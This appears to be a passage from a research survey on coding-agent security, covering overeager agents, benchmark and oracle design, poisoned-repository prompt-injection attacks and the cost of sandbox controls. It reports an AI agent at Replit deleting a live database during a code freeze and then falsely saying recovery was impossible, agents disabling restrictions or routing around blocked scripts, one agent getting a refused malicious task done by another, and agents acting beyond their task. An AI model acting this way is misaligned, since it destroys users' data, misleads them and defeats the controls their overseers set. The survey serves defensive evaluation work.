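
The researchers argue that a stated limit lets an agent match the wording instead of working out the boundaries itself, so a benchmark that always states the limits would make agents look safer than they are. The warning is fair, and the same result suggests that stating the limits is worthwhile for users.

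The size of the benefit is uncertain, though. In the main set of 500 scenarios, which varied several other features at once, the difference between no stated limit and an explicit one was only 2.6 points for GLM-4.6 and 3.1 points for MiniMax-M2.7, and neither was statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the small test on MiniMax-M2.7 with no stated limit, the overeager rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

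The result could matter for teams of agents because an orchestrator often rewrites the user's request before passing it on. If the orchestrator leaves out "don't touch anything else", the subagent may be in the same position as the agents that never saw the limits. The study didn't test delegation, so this is a plausible inference.

### A second study reverses the ranking

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, tested the same four harnesses with five models, for a total of 10,000 runs. Overall, 19.5% were overeager, but OpenHands went from the lowest rate of the four harnesses to the highest:

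| Harness | Average overeager rate |
|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36.2% |
| Codex | 16.1% |
| Claude Code | 14.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 11.2% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands's rate of overeager runs rose from 1.1% in the first study to 42.8% in the second. Changes in the test probably explain at least part of the increase. The second study also counted a run as overeager if the agent added or removed any file outside the expected set, even one that the user would have accepted, so an agent that leaves harmless helper files behind would score much worse. The researchers also added wording or files that put pressure on the agent, and directed part of each test towards the kinds of scenario that had already caused trouble. They acknowledge that the results therefore measure how often overeager behaviour can be provoked, not how common it is in ordinary work.

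*SNARE* attributes 56% of the explained variation in overeager rates to the harness, 21% to the model, and the rest to the way the two combine. Much of the harness's share seems to come from OpenHands. Without it, average rates ranged from 11.2% to 16.1% across the other three harnesses and from 5.5% to 20.3% across the five models. In both studies, the same model can behave very differently in different harnesses, but the results don't provide a reliable ranking.

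### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, a single agent on Replit, a platform for building applications with AI, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business-software community. The database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to SaaStr, the user had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

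Those warnings were only text in the conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Its default setup also used one database for both development and live customer data, so any destructive command the agent ran during development could reach the live records. SaaStr admits it had never considered that the two might share a database.

The agent then stated that recovery was impossible. Jason Lemkin of SaaStr nevertheless recovered the data, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). SaaStr describes the false statement as an attempt at concealment, but also notes that the agent lacked access to Replit's documentation on backups, so missing information could explain the statement just as well.

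SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent's output attributed the deletion to panic. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The shared database and the unenforced freeze are better documented, and Replit could fix both.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and accepted that the platform should have made it impossible. Within days, Replit announced separate development and live databases, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a real code freeze, since the agent still has to leave that mode to do any work.

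Replit now documents how users can confirm that a published application uses its managed live database, including by checking for database connections they added themselves. This check is sensible because such a connection might bypass the default separation.

The incident supports the complaint about defaults better than the survey does, because the vendor changed the setting after it caused harm. But a single case doesn't show how often similar deletions happen.

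### When a restriction blocks the task

An overeager agent takes extra steps when nothing prevents it, but an agent may also try to get around a control meant to stop it. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that in October 2026 the security firm Forever Security described an agent that disabled a restriction to complete a command. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, said the firm had seen similar behaviour elsewhere and that organizations should expect it.

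Forever Security's tests don't establish how often this happens, but other experiments also show agents working around refusals. When the coder in the AutoGen team refused to write malicious code, the team found another agent to write it. In one of the runtime tests by Zhu and colleagues, a harness rejected an unauthorized script, and the agent then ran it through a program that the harness allowed.

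An agent may work around a blocked command because it handles the block like any other error, even if the model doesn't generally prioritise the task over security. The settings that stop Claude Code from retrying commands outside its sandbox therefore matter most when nobody is approving its actions.

### Whose decision is it to trust a project?

Many coding tools ask users whether they trust a project, and vendors sometimes rely on the answer when deciding whether a security flaw is their responsibility.

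Forever Security found flaws in the browsers built into Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a single file in a hostile project could read files elsewhere on the user's computer. OpenAI and Microsoft had not fixed the problem in Codex and VS Code by 29 October 2026.

Anthropic and Microsoft both declined Forever Security's reports and pointed to the trust prompt. They argue that users decide whether to trust a project and accept the risk if they do, much as Anthropic argued about GhostApproval. The argument has some force, because a harness usually can't tell whether a stranger's build script is safe, while the user may know where the project came from.

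Weizman replied that refusing trust makes an AI harness unusable, so everyone accepts and the prompt does not protect users. The evidence on approval fatigue makes it plausible that users accept habitually, but "unusable" seems too strong. When Zhu and colleagues marked projects as untrusted in five harnesses, Gemini CLI refused to start, but the other four still passed every check on the legitimate work. Those tasks were small, and a project that depends on its own hooks or tools might lose more functionality.

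The vendors' argument is weaker when a project can reach files outside its own folder. A user who trusts a project to run its tests has not obviously agreed to let it read login keys stored elsewhere. VS Code and Claude Desktop already had a check meant to keep a local page inside the project, but the attack got around it. Anthropic also declined Forever Security's report but accepted as valid one that Noma Security filed a day later. Help Net Security doesn't explain why Anthropic treated them differently.

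A single yes-or-no prompt forces users to accept too much at once. A harness could ask separately about a project's instructions, its scripts and its access to outside tools. Users may answer the extra questions carelessly, so the harness should keep the rest of the computer off limits whatever they answer.

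## How security is measured and frameworks are compared

Qu and colleagues found OpenHands the least overeager of four harnesses in one study and the most overeager in the next, after they changed the scenarios and the counting method. The results of attack tests depend just as much on test design. A low attack success rate can mean that the harness blocks attacks, that the attack was weak, or that the agent gave up before reaching it.

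### What a sound test needs

A sound test starts with a legitimate task and an oracle that checks whether the agent completed it. Researchers then add an attack that leaves the task solvable, because if the attack made the task impossible, a careful agent would score no better on utility than a careless one.

A benchmark needs to check whether the attack succeeded separately from whether the agent completed the user's task, because an agent can do what both the user and the attacker wanted in the same run, or fail at both. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), the paper introducing WASP, a test of web-browsing agents, attributed much of the security it observed to "security by incompetence", meaning that the agents began to follow the attacker's instructions but couldn't finish.

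*CARI* (2026) pairs each malicious request with a harmless one that reaches the coding agent through the same failing test. The pairing is meant to detect defences that refuse too much, as CaMeL did on AgentDyn. An agent that ignored everything in test output would stop the attacks but fail the harmless requests.

To compare frameworks, researchers have to use the same model, tasks, attacks, time limits and security settings in each. Otherwise they can't tell which difference caused the result.

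### Four rates

Suppose researchers make N runs with an attack present. For run i, let uᵢ be 1 if the agent completed the user's task and 0 if it didn't, and let kᵢ be 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Three rates follow:

- Utility under attack: U = (1/N) Σ uᵢ
- Attack success rate: A = (1/N) Σ kᵢ
- Safe-useful rate: S = (1/N) Σ uᵢ(1 − kᵢ)

The fourth, utility without attack, is the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that AgentDojo measures it on legitimate tasks alone, then measures utility under attack on combinations of those tasks with injected ones. On that benchmark, the utility of GPT-4o, an older model, fell from 69% without attack to 50% under attack.

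The safe-useful rate counts only the runs in which the agent completed the task and the attack failed. U and A alone don't determine it, because they don't show how often the two successes happened together. They only limit it to a range:

max(0, U − A) ≤ S ≤ min(U, 1 − A)

HarnessSecurity-Bench adds up individual checks instead of whole runs, so its published averages don't give a safe-useful rate.

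### Poisoned repositories

The difference matters in *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tests what happens when a developer asks a coding agent to work on a downloaded project that an attacker has altered. The study is by a different team from HarnessSecurity-Bench's.

The researchers chose 20 real open-source repositories in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. They gave the agent four tasks: install and build the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug, or add a requested feature. They combined these tasks with four ways of wording the request and three sets of skills and rules, giving 48 combinations. Each combination ran in all 20 repositories with two ways of placing the hostile code, for 1,920 runs in total.

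One Codex agent with GPT-5.4 worked in each run and never had to ask for approval. The hostile code tried to send out a secret that the researchers had planted, and an attack counted as successful if their server received it. The last column below is calculated from the two before it:

| Task | Attack success | Agent warned the user | Task completed | Completed safely | Share of completed tasks with a successful attack |
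|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install and build | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% | 32% |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% | 49% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% | 7% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% | 20% |

When the user asked for the tests, the agent succeeded in 68.7% of runs, but the attacker also got the secret in about half of those, so the safe-useful rate was only 34.9%. From the completion and attack rates alone, the safe-useful rate could have been anywhere from 23.2% to 54.5%.

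In the runs without added skills or rules, the agent read the altered file in 72% of test runs and 86% of installation runs. Among the runs where it read the file, the attack succeeded in 51% of test runs and 26% of installation runs. The researchers suggest that agents inspect build configuration for problems but treat test files as something to run. The warning rates fit this explanation, though the experiment doesn't test it directly.

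The completion rates are less certain than the attack rates. For runs without added skills or rules, one of the paper's tables shows that 64.3% were completed and 46.3% were completed safely, but another shows that only 36.8% were completed. Safe completions can't outnumber completions, so the two tables must use different tests of success. The researchers also apparently made no runs in clean copies of the repositories, so it is unclear how much the attacks reduced completion.

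### How users phrase requests

To find realistic wordings, the researchers collected 1,296 prompts from social-media screenshots and kept 635. A language model scored the 635 prompts on 12 features, such as vagueness and emotional tone, and a clustering program sorted them into 15 styles. The researchers picked the three styles whose attack results differed most from those of a plain request in a preliminary experiment. Another model rewrote each task in those styles.

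| Wording | Attack success | Task completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25.8% | 62.3% | 42.5% |
| Chatty and vague | 21.1% | 58.0% | 41.5% |
| Very short and indirect | 20.5% | 54.7% | 40.5% |
| Vague, with typing errors | 26.5% | 61.4% | 41.8% |

Only the very short requests differed significantly from the plain ones in attack success (adjusted odds ratio 0.71, 95% interval 0.51 to 0.98). This is weak evidence because the researchers had selected the styles for their unusual results, and the difference would not remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

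*Beyond the Payload* also gives two opposite explanations for the effect. One passage suggests that a vague request makes the agent explore more and discover the hostile files, while another suggests that the agent does less. The second explanation fits the data better. In one repository, the agent made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands after a plain request. After a short request, it made 37 calls, ran two test commands, and stopped before it reached the hostile code. Writing shorter requests would not help users, because the agent also completed fewer tasks and the safe-useful rate was slightly lower.

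Adding security rules to the agent's instructions raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.5% to 14.8%, but attack success barely changed (22.6% and 22.3%). The agent often warned after the hostile code had run.

### How oracles make mistakes

Researchers use three main kinds of oracle, and each tends to make different errors:

| Oracle | What it examines | What it can miss | What it can count wrongly |
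|---|---|---|---|
| State check | Files, databases and servers after the run | Harm that leaves nothing in the places it examines, such as reading a private file | A change with an innocent cause |
| Trace check | The agent's commands and tool calls | Harm inside a program that the agent started | An action that the agent tried but a control blocked |
| Model judge | The record of the run, as read by a language model | A false claim that the agent finished the task | General caution that it takes for a specific warning |

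State checks are usually the safest choice when the harm is easy to define in advance. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu et al.) does not rely on trace patterns or model judges alone, because an agent can refuse in words and still make the forbidden tool call. But a final check of the files can miss what happened earlier in the run, so *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo et al., 2026) also records process and network events from the operating system.

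Model judges are useful for checks that are hard to write as a fixed program, such as whether the agent warned the user. *Beyond the Payload* used GPT-4o for this check. Two people then labelled 192 of the runs and, after settling their disagreements, found warnings in 20. GPT-4o also flagged 20 runs, but three of those contained no warning, and it missed three that did.

The judge's errors cancelled out in that total, but they may not do so elsewhere. The judge recorded a warning in 3 of the 172 runs that had none, a false-positive rate of 1.7%. The study's warning rates for fixing bugs and adding features were 1.3% and 1.5%, so false positives could account for all the warnings recorded in those two tasks.

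The threshold at which a judge counts an attack as successful can also affect the result. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, most scenarios combined a fixed check for the harmful action with a model that scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10. An attack needed more than 7 on every criterion, including how well the answer concealed it. The researchers based that threshold on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data.

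The attacker's text can mislead a judge, as it can a reviewing agent. Kuang and colleagues tell their judge to treat everything in the record as evidence, not as instructions. They use the judge only to score how severe the behaviour was, so a misled judge wouldn't change their attack success rate.

An automated attacker that searches for a high score may find a flaw in the oracle instead of in the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

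### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks lets researchers give every system the same test and repeat it after an update. But it understates the risk, because real attackers can adapt to a defence, as Nasr and colleagues did with the 12 they tested.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of a single agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The strongest existing attack in AgentDojo's office environment succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The team developed the new attacks on some tasks and tested them on others, so their success didn't depend on the details of a particular task.

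CAISI also repeated five malicious tasks 25 times each, which raised the average attack success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always produce at least one success. The smaller rise means the chance of success varied a lot from case to case. The consequences ranged from a harmless email to running a malicious program, so the average over the five tasks is a poor guide to the damage to expect.

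Testing a model with attacks developed against a weaker one can make it look safer than it is. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks found against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around.

For EvoRiskBench, Kuang and colleagues tried each candidate attack three times on one combination of model and harness and kept only those that succeeded at least twice. This favours attacks that work on that combination, so the benchmark could exaggerate the vulnerability of similar systems and miss attacks that would work on different ones.

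*Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (2026) objects that the strongest attackers used in tests are largely theoretical, because they know the defence in full and have far more resources than someone who can only query a deployed agent. That is a good reason to test weaker adaptive attackers as well, but not to go back to fixed attacks, since even an ordinary attacker can reword an attack that fails.

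The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants in the competition made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

### What a small number of trials can show

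If no attack succeeds in ten trials, the true success rate could still be fairly high. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, has a simple upper limit when there are no successes in n trials:

upper limit = z² / (n + z²)

If none of n attacks succeeds, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for the attack success rate is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. That limit is about 28% for 10 trials and 4% for 100. CapScope stopped all 15 attacks delivered through test output, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 20%.

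Comparing two frameworks takes more runs than testing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 5% and 10%, researchers need roughly 430 independent runs of each framework. Many tests of coding agents are much smaller, so they can show that a control stops nearly all attacks but can't rank two fairly good controls.

Repeated runs in the same project also provide less information than runs in new projects. *Beyond the Payload* has about 480 runs per task, but they all come from the same 20 repositories. Its intervals are calculated as if the runs were independent, so they are probably too narrow. No interval of this kind covers attacks that the researchers didn't try.

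### The main benchmarks for coding agents

Zhu and colleagues compared HarnessSecurity-Bench with ten earlier tests of coding agents, including CapScope's. The table combines their classification with the two other benchmarks from 2026:

| Benchmark | Harnesses | Attack routes | Utility measured | Oracle for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIShellJack | 2 | Instruction files | No | Trace |
| QueryIPI | 5 | Tool descriptions | No | Model judge |
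| IssueTrojanBench | 3 | Repository, outside services | No | State and trace |
| Skill-Inject | 3 | Skills | Yes | Model judge |
| PoisonedSkills | 4 | Skills | No | Trace and model judge |
| SkillHarm | 4 | Skills | Yes | State |
| RepoGuardBench | 2 | Repository, instruction files | Yes | State and trace |
| CodeIPI | 1 | Repository | Yes | State and trace |
| RedCode-Exec | 3 | The user's own request | No | State and trace |
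| CapScope | 1 | Repository, instruction files, tools | Yes | State |
| HarnessSecurity-Bench | 6 | Repository, instructions, tools, memory, outside services | Yes | State and recorded events |
| *Beyond the Payload* | 3 | Repository | Yes, with a safe-useful rate | Record on the attacker's server |
| EvoRiskBench | 3 | Nine routes, including messages from other agents and delegated tasks | Yes, under attack | State, trace and system events |

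Half of the ten earlier tests don't measure utility, so they can't detect excessive refusals.

These benchmarks provide little evidence about teams of agents. EvoRiskBench comes closest in its choice of attacks, with 50 cases where the attack arrives in a message from another agent and 50 where it arrives through a delegated task. But it doesn't vary the number of agents or the rules for delegation. Its Codex set-up relies on OpenAI's separate Agents SDK for messages between agents, so those results don't describe Codex alone.

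CapScope's experiment varies the delegation rules but always uses the same team of four agents. Bowers, Khapre and Kalita varied the number of agents from one to three, but on short Python problems, while Malla and Siby compared one agent with several on web tasks. None of these experiments varies both team size and the agents' rights, so they can't show whether strict delegation rules offset the extra risk of adding agents.

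### Why a ranking can change

In EvoRiskBench, attack success seems to depend far more on the model than on the harness. Kuang and colleagues ran 450 attack cases on every combination of three models and three harnesses (Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw). The average attack success rate was 58.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, 49.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.4% for Claude Opus 5, while the harness averages differed by at most 5.4 percentage points.

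This conclusion depends heavily on Claude Opus 5. The other two models differ by only 9.7 points, less than the 16.8-point gap between the DeepSeek model's rates in Codex (68.4%) and Claude Code (51.6%). *Beyond the Payload* also found a large gap between harnesses, with GPT-5.4 letting through 22.6% of attacks in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, although it also completed fewer tasks in OpenCode.

An agent can resist most attacks and still do very little useful work. Claude Opus 5 completed 73% of the EvoRiskBench tasks in Claude Code but only 30% in OpenClaw and 27% in Codex. Kuang and colleagues attribute the model's resistance to attacks partly to safety mechanisms that refuse or interrupt risky operations. They don't report completion rates without attacks, so it is unclear how much legitimate work those mechanisms blocked.

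*Beyond the Payload* describes Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the most resistant combination, with an attack success rate of 6.6%, but reports no completed tasks in the same 610 runs. The most likely reason is a fault in the set-up or scoring, since the agent completed some tasks when it had extra skills. Until someone explains the zero completion rate, the low attack success rate is poor evidence of security. The comparison with Codex also changes both the model and the harness, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

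Studies of the same product may test different versions and settings. *Beyond the Payload* used Codex 0.130.0, while EvoRiskBench used Codex 0.154.0 with approval prompts and the built-in sandbox turned off. EvoRiskBench's 68.4% figure therefore describes Codex without protections that many users have by default, and could be quite different with them on.

The ranking of frameworks can also change with what the attacker controls. ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse ranked in a different order when the attacker controlled agents rather than the user's request. A ranking based on poisoned repositories is most relevant to developers who download unfamiliar projects, and less relevant to those whose agents mostly read web pages.

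Even a fair average can misstate the risk to a particular team. Of the roughly 60 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in EvoRiskBench, 17 used content from the network to make the agent delete or corrupt important data. Attacks of this kind succeeded in 17 of 30 runs, including all ten in Claude Code. Ten runs is a small sample, but the lower Wilson limit for Claude Code is still 72%, so this result is more relevant than the 4.4% average to teams whose agents can both fetch outside content and delete files.

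## What security controls cost in completed tasks and money

Security controls can leave tasks unfinished or increase the user's bill from the model provider, and an attack success rate measures neither effect. Three studies from 2026 measured one or both by giving coding agents the same tasks with and without restrictions.

### One set of tasks under three policies

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured only cost and ran no attacks. Their tool, Boundary-Bench, adds restrictions to an existing benchmark, in this case Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a shell. They tested 12 model-harness pairs. Each pair attempted every task three times at each of three policy levels, for a total of 9,612 scored runs.

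At the open level, the agent runs as administrator, with a writable file system and unrestricted internet access. The middle level removes only the administrator rights. The strict level also makes most folders outside the workspace read-only and sends all traffic through a proxy that allows 205 domains. Every program the agent starts inherits these limits. Nobody tells the agent about the policy, so it runs into the limits when a download returns an error or the operating system blocks a write.

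The costs in the table below are for one pass through all 89 tasks. Claude models ran in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex, Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build, and the other four models in the Terminus-2 harness.

| Model | Success, open to strict | Change in points | Cost, open to strict | Change | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% to 74.9% | −7.1 | $46 to $123 | +167% | × 2.9 |
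| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% to 74.2% | −9.7 | $46 to $59 | +29% | × 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% to 67.8% | −11.2 | $316 to $375 | +19% | × 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% to 63.3% | −11.6 | $123 to $164 | +33% | × 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% to 65.2% | −12.3 | $215 to $290 | +35% | × 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% to 44.2% | −15.4 | $19 to $26 | +36% | × 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% to 63.3% | −15.7 | $25 to $30 | +23% | × 1.5 |
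| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% to 40.4% | −16.5 | $20 to $27 | +34% | × 1.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% to 54.7% | −17.6 | $25 to $37 | +47% | × 1.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% to 55.8% | −17.6 | $30 to $39 | +31% | × 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% to 53.9% | −18.0 | $13 to $15 | +16% | × 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% to 55.1% | −18.3 | $114 to $138 | +21% | × 1.6 |

For every pair, task completion fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and spending rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 kept the most success but had by far the largest increase in spending. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase but lost 18 points.

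The last column, which is calculated from the published figures, combines the two losses. With C for the cost and s for the success rate, the cost of each completed task rises by a factor of:

(C_strict / C_open) × (s_open / s_strict)

On this measure, eleven of the twelve pairs fall between 1.4 and 1.9, and Grok 4.5 is the exception at 2.9. At the open level, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 both cost about $46 and have similar success rates, so a company would have little reason to prefer GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the strict policy, their success rates are still close, but Grok 4.5 costs about twice as much.

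Most of the average loss in completed tasks came from removing the agent's administrator rights. Average success across the 12 pairs was 73.7% at the open level, 61.4% at the middle level, which removed those rights, and 59.4% at the strict level, which added file and network limits. Those limits could cause a larger loss on their own, because some of the tasks they would block may have already failed for lack of administrator rights.

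The harness also affects the loss. When Davidovich and colleagues moved Grok 4.5 from Grok Build to Codex, its loss under the strict policy rose from 7.1 to 13.9 points, although spending rose by a smaller percentage.

Small differences between neighbouring rows mean little because each task had only three runs. The results in the Claude Fable 5 row come partly from Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety system passed 29.9% of Fable 5's requests to it.

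### Tasks that the policy made impossible

A success rate counts a task as failed even if nobody could have completed it, so Davidovich and colleagues checked whether each task still had a solution under the strict policy. The benchmark's own reference solution still worked for 50 tasks. For another 32, they wrote a new solution that obeyed the policy.

The other seven tasks have no permitted solution. Six require the agent to write to a folder that the policy makes read-only, for example to install a program for every user of the machine. The seventh requires a data file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets that isn't on the list of allowed domains. Agents still passed that task 13 times because the grader checked only for the expected number, which the models may have memorized in training.

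Five graders also checked for a detail that the task didn't require and the policy blocked. One task was to build the SQLite database program. Agents built a working copy in the project folder, but the grader checked only where an administrator would have installed it, so every run failed. After the researchers changed the grader to check the project folder as well, 80.6% of the runs passed. Correcting a second grader raised success on its task from 0% to 19.4%, and correcting the other three made no difference.

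On the 82 solvable tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The 65.1% figure appears to include the corrected graders, because the results for the individual pairs, which use the original graders, average 63.9%. The average loss is therefore 7.4 points on solvable tasks with fair grading, compared with about 14 points on the full set. Impossible tasks and faulty graders account for roughly half of that 14-point loss.

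An organization could still suffer that half of the loss in practice if its own instructions call for system-wide installation. But it could often recover the loss by changing them to install in the project folder, without weakening the policy.

### Why agents fail at tasks that are still possible

The failures on the 82 solvable tasks break down as follows:

| Outcome | Open | Administrator rights removed | Strict |
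|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Agents hardly ever gave up because of the policy. About 59% of the additional failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. The time limits come from a benchmark designed for unrestricted agents, so a company that gave its agents more time would probably complete more tasks and pay more for them.

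The extra spending comes mainly from workarounds. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strict policy. When the task was building a compiler, success stayed at 84% but the median cost rose 2.9 times. When it was training an image classifier, success fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost rose 3.0 times. In both tasks, an agent that couldn't install a tool in the usual way typically built it from source or found a substitute for the data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, so the cost increase alone doesn't show whether the policy lowered the success rate.

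Agents also spend effort on requests that the controls keep refusing. In runs that hit a network block, the proxy refused an average of 10.5 requests, and an estimated 62% of all network refusals were for destinations it had already blocked. Some of these repeat requests came from package installers, which retry automatically. Refused file writes weren't repeated in this way, perhaps because the error looks final. Listing the permitted domains at the start might save some of this effort, but the experiment kept the policy hidden, so it didn't test this.

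Reference solutions turn out to be a good predictor of where the losses fall:

| Reference solution under the strict policy | Tasks | Success, open to strict | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still works | 50 | 73.8% to 71.8% | × 1.14 |
| Breaks, but another solution exists | 32 | 70.3% to 54.5% | × 2.59 |

The two groups of tasks were about equally hard before the restrictions, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. A reference solution shows one ordinary way to do the task, and an agent is likely to try something similar first. If the policy blocks that approach, the agent has to find another.

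A company could replay its existing build and release scripts under a proposed policy, without any model calls, to see which ones break. For each script that breaks, the company could supply the missing tool in advance or write down the permitted route for its agents.

None of these results measures how much protection the strict policy provides. The policy allows connections to github.com and all of Amazon's cloud addresses, so data could still be stolen through them. It also lets the agent read any file its user account can open. Closing these gaps would presumably mean fewer completed tasks or higher spending. The researchers work at Accomplish AI, which also paid for the runs.

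### Nine controls switched on and off

HarnessSecurity-Bench measures protection and cost together. Zhu and colleagues built 23 tasks in six programming languages, with a separate set of two to four tasks for each of nine security mechanisms. They ran the tasks in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, gptme and Qwen Code, always with GLM-5.2 as the model.

Wherever a harness allowed it, they ran each task ten times with the mechanism on and ten times with it off, keeping the other settings the same. The full experiment has 2,500 runs. Some harnesses don't let users switch a particular mechanism, so the number in each comparison varies. The rates below are shares of checks passed, and every run contained an attack:

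| Mechanism turned on | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off to on | Change in points | Utility, off to on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 6 | 29.2% to 95.6% | +66.4 | 77.1% to 95.4% | +18.3 |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% to 0.8% | −56.3 | 90.9% to 66.4% | −24.5 |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% to 50.0% | −48.1 | 99.2% to 97.7% | −1.5 |
| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% to 46.9% | −48.1 | 81.6% to 81.9% | +0.3 |
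| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% to 1.3% | −40.4 | 94.6% to 99.8% | +5.2 |
| Project marked as untrusted | 5 | 75.3% to 40.3% | −35.0 | 100% to 80.0% | −20.0 |
| MCP permissions | 6 | 82.2% to 54.2% | −28.1 | 73.3% to 73.9% | +0.5 |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% to 0.8% | −7.5 | 69.8% to 35.8% | −34.0 |
| Prompt-injection filter | 1 | 26.7% to 23.3% | −3.3 | 85.0% to 83.1% | −1.9 |

Auto-approve is the only mechanism in the table that removes a protection. With it off, Qwen3.8-27B, another language model, answered the permission requests in place of a person. The 18.3-point utility gain therefore measures the work this reviewer blocked, and a person might have blocked more or less.

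Results for individual harnesses also differed widely from the averages. In Gemini CLI, the reviewer kept attack success at 3.3%, and removing it raised utility by only 2.3 points. In Qwen Code, the reviewer stopped every attack but cut utility to 50.0%, compared with 94.6% under auto-approve. In Codex, the reviewer made little difference to utility and still let 81.7% of the attack checks succeed. How much approvals reduce utility evidently depends on which actions a harness submits for approval and how it describes them.

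The effect of path restrictions differed even more sharply across the four frameworks, so the average attack success rate of 46.9% is not representative of any of them. The restrictions reduced attack success from 100% to 0% in Codex and from 90% to 0% in gptme, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code and around 90% in Qwen Code.

### How much protection each lost point buys

One way to compare the mechanisms is to divide the fall in attack success by the fall in utility. With A for attack success and U for utility:

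ratio = (A_off − A_on) / (U_off − U_on)

The results differ enormously:

- Read-only mode: 7.5 / 34.0 = 0.22
- Network isolation: 56.3 / 24.5 = 2.3
- Command allowlist: 48.1 / 1.5 = about 32

In the experiment, an allowlist gave about 14 times as much protection per point of task performance lost as network isolation did, but several features of the experiment make this ratio unreliable.

Even without the controls, some attacks succeeded far more often than others. In the read-only tasks, only 8.3% of the attack checks succeeded with read-only mode off, so even a perfect control could not have scored above 0.25. If each control is ranked by the share of attacks it stopped that would otherwise have succeeded, the allowlist drops from first place to last. Network isolation stopped almost all of these attacks, read-only mode stopped nine out of ten, and the allowlist stopped about half.

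The allowlist's ratio is also based on very few failures. With the allowlist on, agents failed ten more of the 660 checks than with it off. Five more failures would have lowered the ratio to about 21, and five fewer would have raised it to about 63.

A further difficulty is that the tasks determine how much there is to lose. The read-only tasks asked for changes to files, so a mode that prevents changes was bound to fail them. For network isolation, the published counts allow a more exact calculation. Let w be the share of checks that need the network and p the share of those checks that agents pass when the network is open. If isolation prevents nearly all of this work, then:

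utility lost ≈ w × p

In the experiment, 180 of the 660 checks needed the network, and agents passed 163 of those with isolation off. Multiplying the two shares (0.27 × 0.91) gives a loss of about 25 points, almost exactly the measured loss. If only 5% of a project's work needed the network, the same calculation would give a loss of about 4.5 points. If the same control gave the same protection there, the ratio of protection to loss would rise from 2.3 to about 12.

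The ratio is still useful for comparing two settings on the same tasks and attacks. For example, a company could use it to choose between two allowlists for its own repository.

### Costs that utility doesn't show

Zhu and colleagues also report token use, which makes the allowlist look more expensive. Across the six harnesses, input tokens rose from 35.0 million to 79.4 million when the allowlist was turned on. Claude Code accounts for about two thirds of the increase, but the total for the other five still rose by about half. Network isolation raised input tokens by 42%, and the denylist raised them by only 7% in the four harnesses that could turn it on or off.

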